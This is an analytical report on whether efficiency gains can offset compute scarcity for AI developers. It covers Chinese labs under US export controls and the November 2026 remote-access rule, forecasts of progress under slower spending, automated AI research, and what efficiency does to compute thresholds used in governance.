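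More inference suits a developer that wants a few very good answers, whether for research, a hacking operation or a high score on a published test. It is a poor fit for serving millions of customers, because it shifts spending from training, which the developer pays for once, to inference, which it pays for every time someone uses the model. DeepSeek-V3.2 shows that a modest increase is affordable, and a small memory requirement like V3's helps, but a hundredfold increase would take a great many chips.

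Chinese developers cannot easily get these chips elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, and that controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of producing chips at the scale needed for training and inference. IFP cites reports that Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60% of the H100's inference performance. Inference capacity is scarce even without export controls. Emberson and Sevilla of Epoch AI (2026) estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to supply them.

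## How developers short of chips have fared in 2025 and 2026

Chinese developers had far less compute than their American rivals throughout 2025 and 2026, and in November 2026 the United States moved to cut their supply further. Their record is the best available test of the second premise in the argument from scarcity, that efficiency gains can replace much of the missing compute.

If the premise is right, the capability gap between Chinese and American models should hold steady or narrow even while the compute gap widens. If compute matters more, the capability gap should widen too, but only after some months, because developers train each model on chips they had well before its release. A steady capability gap supports the premise if the compute gap grew in the meantime, but if the compute gap stayed the same, it shows only that both sides improved their methods at a similar pace.

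### The gap in months and in index points

Epoch AI tracks the gap between American and Chinese models with its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. On this scale, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. American companies have built every leading model since 2023. In data through December 2025, Chinese models trailed them by an average of seven months, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

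The index can also be set beside Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, some of which are speculative.

| Model | Country | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
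| Qwen3-235B (July version) | China | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | United States | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | November 2025 | unknown | 154.0 |

Chinese developers clearly became more efficient during 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored nearly six points more than R1 with almost the same training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3 beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by a similar margin with about the same compute. The second comparison overstates Alibaba's standing against OpenAI, because gpt-oss, which OpenAI gave away, was well below OpenAI's best model. The estimates also leave out the compute behind any teacher model whose answers a developer used.

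These gains did not close the gap. In July 2025 Qwen3 was two points behind Grok 4, and in November Kimi K2 Thinking was nine points behind Gemini 3 Pro. Part of that change is due to timing, because scores jump when new models are released. Between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best American score rose by about 0.9 points a month, so a seven-month lag corresponds to roughly six points, which is between the July and November gaps. Still, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December, scored 144.6, so the Chinese models in this group made no visible progress on the index in the second half of the year.

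Epoch AI's newsletter post *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) concluded that Chinese models had not fallen far behind. It also quoted Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai (also called Zhipu), who had said that the gap might be widening. By June he sounded more confident. Elon Musk had predicted that in early 2027 a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model on offer, and Tang replied that it would not take that long. Near the end of the year, a Hindustan Times article reported this exchange and put the usual Chinese lag at around six months, but it did not explain how this was measured. Musk's date would imply a lag of at least seven months, about the average since 2023.

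### A tenfold difference in compute

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent more still. The gap in training compute was similar, with GPT-5 using about 14 times as much as Qwen3, according to the estimates in the table.

If a developer matches a rival's model after seven months with a tenth of the training compute, the compute needed for that capability has fallen about 50-fold a year (10^(12/7)). This is near the top of the 16- to 60-fold range that MIRI measured for catch-up progress, and well above the estimates for methods and data alone. The true rate may be lower, because followers are matching a model from several months earlier that probably took less compute than the rival's latest. But it is high enough to suggest that Chinese developers had help beyond their own training methods.

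Epoch AI considers three ways a developer with little compute could make up for it: inventing better methods, copying those of rivals with more compute, or training on the outputs of those rivals' models. Any of these can offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute only if it helps the developer with less compute much more than the one with more.

Smaller developers have an advantage in trying risky ideas because their training runs are cheaper, so they lose less when an idea fails. A company with an enormous run under way has reason to stay with proven methods. But richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap that Epoch AI puts at around two to one after adjusting for the cost of living. Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and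 reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore thinks the companies with the most compute probably find new methods faster.

Developers can copy a rival's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Even so, a developer that understood a rival's method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep working during that time. Rich companies also copy from poor ones, especially from those that publish their methods, as DeepSeek does.

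Distillation is the most promising of the three, because it helps followers far more than leaders. Epoch AI guesses that it could cut the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold, and by more for a narrow skill such as mathematics. The evidence is thin. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. Epoch AI also expects limits, and would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities.

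On this account, efficiency only partly makes up for a tenfold gap in compute. If distillation saved a factor of four, for example, a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute would still be behind by a factor of 2.5. Epoch AI suggests that the lag held steady because the overall gap in compute probably did not change much either. This is a guess, since few companies disclose their total compute, and the gap in training compute did grow somewhat. If the guess is right, Chinese developers kept pace because their relative shortage did not get much worse, and the years before the new American rule provide little evidence of whether efficiency could offset a growing shortage.

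Not every company aims to stay close to the leader, either. Chinese models are popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and Epoch AI suggests that some Chinese companies may be competing on price. A model that is six months behind but much cheaper can succeed commercially.

### How scarce chips were

Chinese developers faced a milder shortage than the official restrictions suggest. According to an IFP estimate cited by the Hindustan Times, remote access accounted for nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips for another fifth. Without these, the country would have had little more than half as much. The estimate is uncertain because smuggled chips are hard to count, and IFP has argued for tighter controls.

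Renting also gave developers better chips than they could buy legally. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, Josh Chin writes that leading Chinese laboratories still relied on Nvidia hardware for their flagship models, especially in the intensive early stages of training. Many used data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Indonesia. Others had access to large clusters in China containing smuggled chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, although people in the industry said these fell far short of demand. A strong Chinese model from this period is therefore weak evidence of what a developer can do with only the chips export rules allow.

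Even so, engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Journal that research, particularly work on releasing new models, had slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly because they had too little computing capacity. The shortage also affected customers. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions shortly after it released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting use of the updated K3.1 Pro. From mid-November DeepSeek restricted the length of documents its chatbot would read, reportedly to free chips for training.

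Whatever computing power Moonshot saved through K3's architecture, it still could not serve everyone who wanted to use the model. Heim and Huang had expected the controls to have this effect.

### The rule on remote computing

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets the rented share of this supply. It is an interim final rule, which applies immediately while the government collects comments. It took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments are due by 19 January 2027. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from China and certain other countries from using American technology in foreign data centres to train or run advanced models that could support military or intelligence work.

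Under its main provision, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore counts as Chinese.

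Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it counts as roughly 16,000 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch. At the speed of the chips DeepSeek used to train V3, 750 H100s would need about five months to repeat that run.

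Operators have to add up capacity across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources, balance work and replicate data as a single system. A Chinese company could apparently still rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites, which would suit inference much better than one large training run because inference is easy to divide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS can also require a licence by notifying a supplier that it sees an unacceptable risk in a particular shipment. BIS could use this power against such arrangements.

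The rule also applies to chips already abroad. If a data centre starts providing Chinese companies with more than the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it bought the chips for other customers. Operators that were already providing this much when the rule appeared have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they face future export restrictions. In guidance of 1 December, BIS gave the deadline as 17 February 2027, according to VOA. BIS reviews applications case by case.

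Much of the enforcement falls to suppliers, who must check whether a data centre has customers with Chinese owners and keep records of the answers. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, as Jones Day point out, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking. If the data centre will not provide the information, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

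A company like ByteDance can continue some of its ordinary business on rented chips under an exception for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes the exception as narrow because it applies only to systems that do not generate content and requires a submission to BIS.

A separate provision is meant to curb smuggling. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS considers chips sent there more likely than normal to be diverted elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the required monthly reports are made. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an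 exception for preapproved organisations, but BIS's summary of the rule lists only the five countries. The Commerce Department can add more countries and has threatened those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and other measures.

The rule also makes it harder for certain chip designers to have advanced chips made in third countries, and it repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration published in January 2025 but nobody enforced.

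The legal basis for controlling rented compute is open to dispute. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) previously supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. BIS now maintains that renting such capacity to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, when it barred exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review treats this claim with open disbelief, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's position on earlier data centres contestable. As recently as May 2026, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that they needed a licence to send chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. That requirement depends on who receives the chips, and a data centre that rents out its capacity keeps them. If a legal challenge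 to BIS's position succeeded, Chinese companies could regain access to rented compute.

### The first weeks under the rule

Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. On 26 November Reuters reported that the model was behind schedule, and one of its sources said the new restrictions could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to VOA. The restrictions could plausibly lengthen the delay but are unlikely to have caused it, because a model due in November would have been nearly finished when they took effect, and existing rental services had until February to obtain a licence.

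VOA also cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all its overseas computing power could lengthen the time between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year. The loss may be only partial, because BIS may still approve some licences and Moonshot may find capacity below the limit.

Two of China's largest technology companies also expect to be affected. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would come later. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said its shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Banks are reconsidering whether to finance Nvidia chips that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, had planned to buy to serve ByteDance. Daniel Nishball of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese laboratories.

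Large companies can absorb the loss more easily. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiled large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips, and they have priority for the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai have no other profitable business to support them, and they need new models to attract investors. A shortage of chips can therefore leave them with less money, and then with fewer researchers. This is the reverse of the usual argument from scarcity, in which a company that can't buy chips spends the money on better methods.

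Companies that build applications on existing models have noticed little effect from the chip shortage. Jia Zijian, who founded an education technology company, told AFP that few such companies train their own models and that those that do can manage without the most advanced chips. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* also quotes Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, who calls the new rule and the American measures against distillation together a "total lockdown" in the short term.

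Some developers are looking for other ways to rent computing power. Middlemen might lease it in Japan or Kazakhstan, or companies without obvious Chinese ties might lease it in Europe or the United States. The limit applies in those places too, so large deals would require either a licence or hiding the real customer. People in the industry told the Journal that such deals would be risky and that clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find. China could also let in more of the Nvidia H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

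### Training on Huawei chips

The most visible response to the shortage has been to replace Nvidia's chips with Chinese ones. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Ascend chips from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Alibaba is training the next generation of its Qwen models on chips made by its own subsidiary, T-Head, according to The Straits Times. Until recently, Chinese companies used domestic chips mostly for inference and preferred Nvidia's for training.

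Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. It says its clusters, which combine hundreds of thousands of chips, approach the performance of the best American hardware. But it planned to make only about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026, far fewer than customers wanted. Many of these chips are in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is among the largest in China but, by Epoch AI's analysis, has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the United States.

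American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment make it hard for China to expand production. SMIC, the manufacturer Huawei relies on, has limited capacity and cannot make the most advanced chips. CXMT, a Chinese memory company, has begun to produce HBM3, a type of fast memory that Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Even so, Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years to a fifth in 2025, and the bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of the market in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. A larger share does not necessarily mean more compute, since it also rises when foreign chips disappear from the market.

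Like the Chinese suppliers that Liu and colleagues studied, these companies are replacing a missing input rather than learning to need less of it. Replacing Nvidia's chips may even take engineers' time away from improving efficiency, because they have to rewrite software that already worked. Over time, the switch could still do more than algorithmic efficiency to weaken export controls, since a country with enough chips of its own no longer needs a foreign government's permission to buy them abroad.

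### What 2027 could show

The rule has been in force for only a few weeks, so it is too early to tell whether efficiency will make up for the lost compute. Developers are still releasing models they trained before the rule existed, existing rental services may continue until February, and several companies have stockpiles. Nobody outside the government yet knows how many licences BIS will grant.

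Even a full year may not change the national average by much. If China lost all its rented compute, its supply would fall by about a quarter. A developer with a quarter less compute would take about five weeks longer to match a given model if the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, and about three months longer if it falls threefold. This calculation leaves out the slower research that would follow, but the effect would be hard to detect in a lag that has varied between four and 14 months. For a company that had rented three quarters of its compute, the delay would be six to 15 months.

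Individual companies are therefore more informative than the average. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Alibaba is a poor test because it has a stockpile and its own chips. Comparing Moonshot with Z.ai would be a better test, since both are small and unprofitable. If Moonshot loses its rented compute but still releases models as often as Z.ai does, and stays as close to the American leaders, that would be the best evidence so far that efficiency can replace compute. The comparison would still be imperfect, because Z.ai also seems to expect delays from the rule.

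The measures against distillation began at about the same time, which makes their effects harder to distinguish from those of limits on compute. Timing may help to separate the two. If Kyle Chan is right about which releases each measure affects, late updates in early 2027 would point to the measures against distillation, and late or disappointing flagship models later that year would point to limits on compute. Smuggling may also change, since Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips.

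DeepSeek V5 could be the most important single piece of evidence. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. A strong V5 would show that they can, but what it implied about efficiency would depend on how much compute it took. If DeepSeek matched the American models of a few months earlier with another run of around 4 × 10^24 FLOP, better methods would explain much of the result. If it needed ten times as much compute and got it from Huawei, the supply of chips would have recovered and efficiency would have had a smaller shortage to offset.

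A longer lag would be weaker evidence against the second premise than it might seem, because it could grow even if Chinese developers lost no compute and improved their methods as fast as before. American companies are building much larger data centres, and they can use their best models to speed up their own research.

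## What would happen if AI spending slowed

A shortage of money for AI would affect every developer at once, not only those under export controls. No such shortage had occurred by late 2026. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. J.P. Morgan expected AI investment to almost double again in 2027, to nearly $1.4 trillion, and to grow much more slowly from 2028, according to CNA's *Dell, HPE results to put AI demand to the test*.

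Investors were nevertheless uneasy. The five companies had spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft covered its spending from its own cash flow. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

### A forecast based on slower growth in compute

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker estimate how much slower growth in compute would delay AI progress. They measure capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model with a one-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months. OpenAI's compute for training and experiments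 also grew at a fairly steady rate.

The forecast rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. The second is that efficiency follows the ideas-production equation described earlier, with experimental compute as the only input. In the long run, that equation makes efficiency grow at l/b times the rate of experimental compute. If training compute and experimental compute both grow at rate g, then

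growth of the time horizon = c × (1 + l/b) × g,

where c is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. Since the horizon and compute both grew steadily, c must have been constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, which would then double every 14 months.

In this model, scarcity also slows efficiency progress. The 1 in the formula represents larger training runs, and l/b represents the effect of additional experiments on efficiency. The paper cites an estimate of 0.95 for l/b, in which case slower efficiency gains would account for nearly half of the lost progress. It also estimates that efficiency has improved about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range of 2 to 37. Halving the growth of compute would reduce that rate to about 1.9-fold.

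Computing capacity can keep growing when spending slows, because companies keep most of the chips they have already bought. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. If it starts at 100 units, companies add 230 in the first year. The table applies the formula to different levels of purchases in the second year, assuming that a developer's own compute grows in line with the world's and that no chips wear out.

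| Units bought in the second year | Growth of the stock | Doubling time of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 759 (the trend continues) | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| 230 (the same as the year before) | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| 115 (half as many) | 1.35-fold | 28 months |

Purchases only have to stop growing for progress to become less than half as fast.

Whitfill and his co-authors checked the relationship between compute and the time horizon using two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute. They measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred Qwen's from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. The horizon levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps because Meta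 had trained small and large Llama models on the same text. Correcting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

The check supports the first assumption over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it covers only two families. It cannot test the second assumption, because methods stay the same within each family. The claim that less compute would slow efficiency progress therefore depends on the equation.

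The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its spending on compute up to 2030, as reported in September 2025. In this projection, spending never falls, but compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Models would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. They would complete tasks of that length with 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend continued.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the doubling time goes from 7 to 14 months, a milestone two doublings away comes 14 months late and one six doublings away comes 42 months late. The delays would also be longer if the levelling off in the largest models is real. In a version of the forecasting model that allows for it, week-long tasks come seven years late instead of two.

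The projected dates are already outdated. METR's updated measurements, which Tadepalli (2026) uses in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, show the time horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, AI models would reach more of the milestones before spending slowed. The acceleration also casts some doubt on the forecasting model, which is based on steady growth in the horizon. Unless compute growth accelerated by as much, something other than compute contributed to the faster doubling.

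### Whether developers would turn to efficiency

The model leaves out any extra incentive that scarcity might give developers to save compute. In the model, an experiment contributes as much to efficiency when compute is scarce as when it is plentiful, and developers don't change what they look for. If scarcity did lead them to focus more on saving compute, progress would slow less than the forecast suggests.

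Cunningham and colleagues consider two ways this could go. One follows from the scale-dependent gains described earlier. In an extreme case, capability is

min(A, T) × T,

where T is training compute and A is the quality of the methods. If both are 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing while T stays at 100, because the better methods need larger runs to be of use. If training compute stopped growing, capability would eventually stop growing too.

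The other possibility is that developers found methods suited to large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing, and had little reason to look for methods that get more out of small ones. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might start looking for such methods, as some university laboratories already do. The historical record cannot show how much they would find, because the leading companies have never faced such a limit.

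Induced innovation is also less likely in a downturn than under export controls. Under export controls, a company can spend the money it would have spent on chips on researchers instead, but in a downturn it has to spend less on both. Whitfill and his co-authors calculated in an appendix that if staff kept growing as fast as OpenAI's had, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45%, rather than the 50% in their original result. If hiring slowed as well, the figure would remain 50%.

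The incentive to save compute also depends on why spending falls. If customers lose interest, chips stand idle and become cheap to rent, so developers have less reason to save compute. If customers still want AI but nobody will finance data centres, compute becomes more expensive and developers have more reason to save it. In November 2026 the signs pointed to the second case. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years. Yet the bonds of CoreWeave, one of the largest of these companies, yielded almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Borrowing to buy more chips is very hard at that rate.

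### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI seems to have moved from scale to efficiency with GPT-5. Each earlier GPT model had taken roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, a pattern that would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP. Instead, OpenAI used less compute than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. If those chips ran as fast as the ones in DeepSeek-V3's training run, GPT-4.5 would have taken roughly 1 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5.

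OpenAI had reasons other than a shortage of money to change course. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI then concentrated on post-training, where additional compute was bringing larger gains.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* adds that total compute, including experiments, was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. OpenAI's annual R&D compute spending was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it learned how to scale post-training.

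GPT-5 therefore shows that a better model does not always need a larger final training run. But it is poor evidence about a downturn, when OpenAI would have had to shrink that run without spending more on the research that let a smaller run produce a better model.

### AI research on a fixed stock of chips

AI systems could also keep progress going by doing more of the research themselves. Better methods would make these systems better researchers, which would then find still better methods on the same chips. Economists have studied whether this loop could sustain itself without more compute or more people.

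Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop can sustain an acceleration only if the product of three quantities exceeds one. The first is how much efficiency grows for each 1% of growth in research effort, which they put at about 1%. The second is how much capability rises with efficiency, which is about 0.065 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for each 1% gain. The third is how much research effort rises with each additional point of capability. Given the first two values, each additional point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

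For example, a 10% gain in efficiency adds about 0.65 points of capability. If each point adds 15% to research effort, that effort rises by about 10%, enough to produce another 10% gain in efficiency. If each point adds 9%, research effort rises by only about 6%, and each gain is smaller than the last.

The 9% comes from a rough comparison of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Estimates from that time of how much AI sped up engineering work varied and did not clearly show any gain. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain, and going from no gain to a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain, which would put the true figure further below the threshold. But they also think the contribution of each point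 is rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate what the newest models add.

One experiment suggests that adding more AI labour soon stops helping. METR had AI agents look for improvements in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. The agents found some cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to spending on human researchers fell much more slowly.

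Tadepalli asks whether the loop would eventually become strong enough if recent trends continued. He distinguishes the share of research tasks AI can do from the amount of research it gets out of each chip, and both have to improve quickly. If AI becomes more efficient but still cannot do certain tasks, the rest of the research has to wait for the people who do them. If it learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, while new ideas keep getting harder to find.

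By Tadepalli's central estimate, the share of tasks AI can do is growing more than fast enough for progress to sustain itself, but efficiency is growing only just fast enough. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and progress would fade if that figure were below two. When he varied his inputs across the published estimates, progress sustained itself in 49% of the simulations, though he warns that this is not a probability. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rate of efficiency progress, for which published estimates vary widely.

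His calculation also leaves out experimental compute, which is the only input to research in the forecast by Whitfill and his co-authors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) finds mixed evidence on how much experimental compute limits progress. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that progress could not accelerate on fixed compute. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and may get better at it.

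Research labour may not be scarce even if the stock of chips stops growing. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched top researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. These AI researchers would have to share the chips with experiments and paying customers, and in a downturn a company that needs revenue might give the customers priority.

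With automated research, slower spending might therefore slow AI less than the compute forecast suggests. Even if automated research is too weak to sustain an acceleration, it would still add to what people discover, so progress could continue for some time. Present evidence does not show that it could replace the growth in compute lost in a slowdown.

### Whether cheaper AI needs fewer chips

Efficiency gains could themselves cause a slowdown in spending, because companies might need fewer chips if each task takes less compute. But greater efficiency can also increase demand for chips. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found so many new uses for the cheaper power. Economists call this the Jevons effect.

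Whether a more efficient method raises or lowers total compute use depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price. Suppose a new method cuts the compute and price per task to a tenth. If customers then buy 30 times as many tasks, total compute use triples. If they buy only three times as many, it falls by 70%.

So far, efficiency gains and spending have risen together. DeepSeek's models alarmed investors in January 2025 because they seemed to make large purchases of chips unnecessary. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta still expected to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, almost three times the total of about $250 billion that its figures imply for 2024. The research firm Gartner expects spending on AI servers to rise by another 81% in 2027, to $957 billion, partly because inference is growing faster than it had anticipated (Asianet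 Newsable, *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner*, 2026).

These figures are consistent with the Jevons effect but do not measure it. Models also became much more capable over the same period, which would have attracted customers even if prices had not changed. Investors paid for capacity before the demand existed, and some of the rise in server spending reflects higher memory chip prices. For a convincing test, a provider would need to cut the price of an unchanged model and record how much its use increased. The figures are still evidence against the simple prediction that better methods quickly reduce the demand for chips.

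If lower prices led customers to spend more on AI in total, developers could use the extra revenue to buy chips, which could soften a slowdown. In a PYMNTS survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, none planned to cut their AI budget, but the survey ended in July, before the fall in AI shares. Gartner warned in October that revenue from AI would be too low to make all the planned investment profitable. Use of AI could keep growing while the companies that build data centres run out of money.

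### Oversight during a slowdown

A government that monitors large training runs would have fewer to watch, because companies short of money have good reason to postpone them. If less compute also meant slower efficiency gains, existing compute thresholds would stay useful for longer. If efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^25 in about 22 months. At the 1.9-fold rate implied by halving the growth of compute, the same reduction would take about 44 months.

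The danger is that developers would still find better methods and use them in training runs of ordinary size. By the estimates above, for example, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would probably have covered OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but missed its GPT-5. If a slowdown led more companies to train models this way, the size of the final training run would be a less reliable guide to which models were the most capable.

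More developers might also reach the frontier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* notes that the capabilities of leading models are likely to become widely available in less than a year, some of them in open models that run on a personal computer. If the leaders advanced more slowly while others caught up, a government would have more companies to supervise, each with fewer chips. Gartner expects more than 80% of the specialist companies that rent out AI chips to lose their independence by 2030. Bankruptcies could make supervision easier if large cloud companies took over the data centres, because fewer owners would control the chips, or harder if creditors sold the chips in small lots, because governments could lose track of them.

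Research inside AI companies would deserve more attention if spending slowed. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing, because it uses its newest systems internally first. They write that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover this use or don't specify what companies must report. They propose that governments consider requiring each company to report, in a standard form, the share of research contributions that come from AI, the pace of efficiency gains, and how it divides spending among people, experiments and AI researchers. With those figures, a regulator could tell whether a company's models were still gaining capability at the same pace after it stopped enlarging its training runs.

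## What efficiency gains do to each form of compute governance

The third premise of the argument from scarcity is that compute governance works only while dangerous capabilities require large, visible amounts of compute. Efficiency gains reduce those amounts, whether or not scarcity caused the gains. But governments use different forms of compute governance for different purposes, so a gain that makes one form ineffective can leave another largely intact.

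### Thresholds

The purpose of a training-compute threshold is to pick out models that may be dangerous before anyone has tested them. It misses such a model once a developer can build one with less compute than the threshold. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, it reaches 10^24 after

ln(100) / ln(g) years.

Another hundredfold fall, to 10^22 operations, takes the same amount of time. A single Nvidia H100 would perform about that many operations in a year if it ran at the speed of the chips that trained DeepSeek-V3.

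| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP | Years from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold (small models on fixed data) | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| 3-fold (pre-training, 2012 to 2023) | 4.2 | 8.4 |
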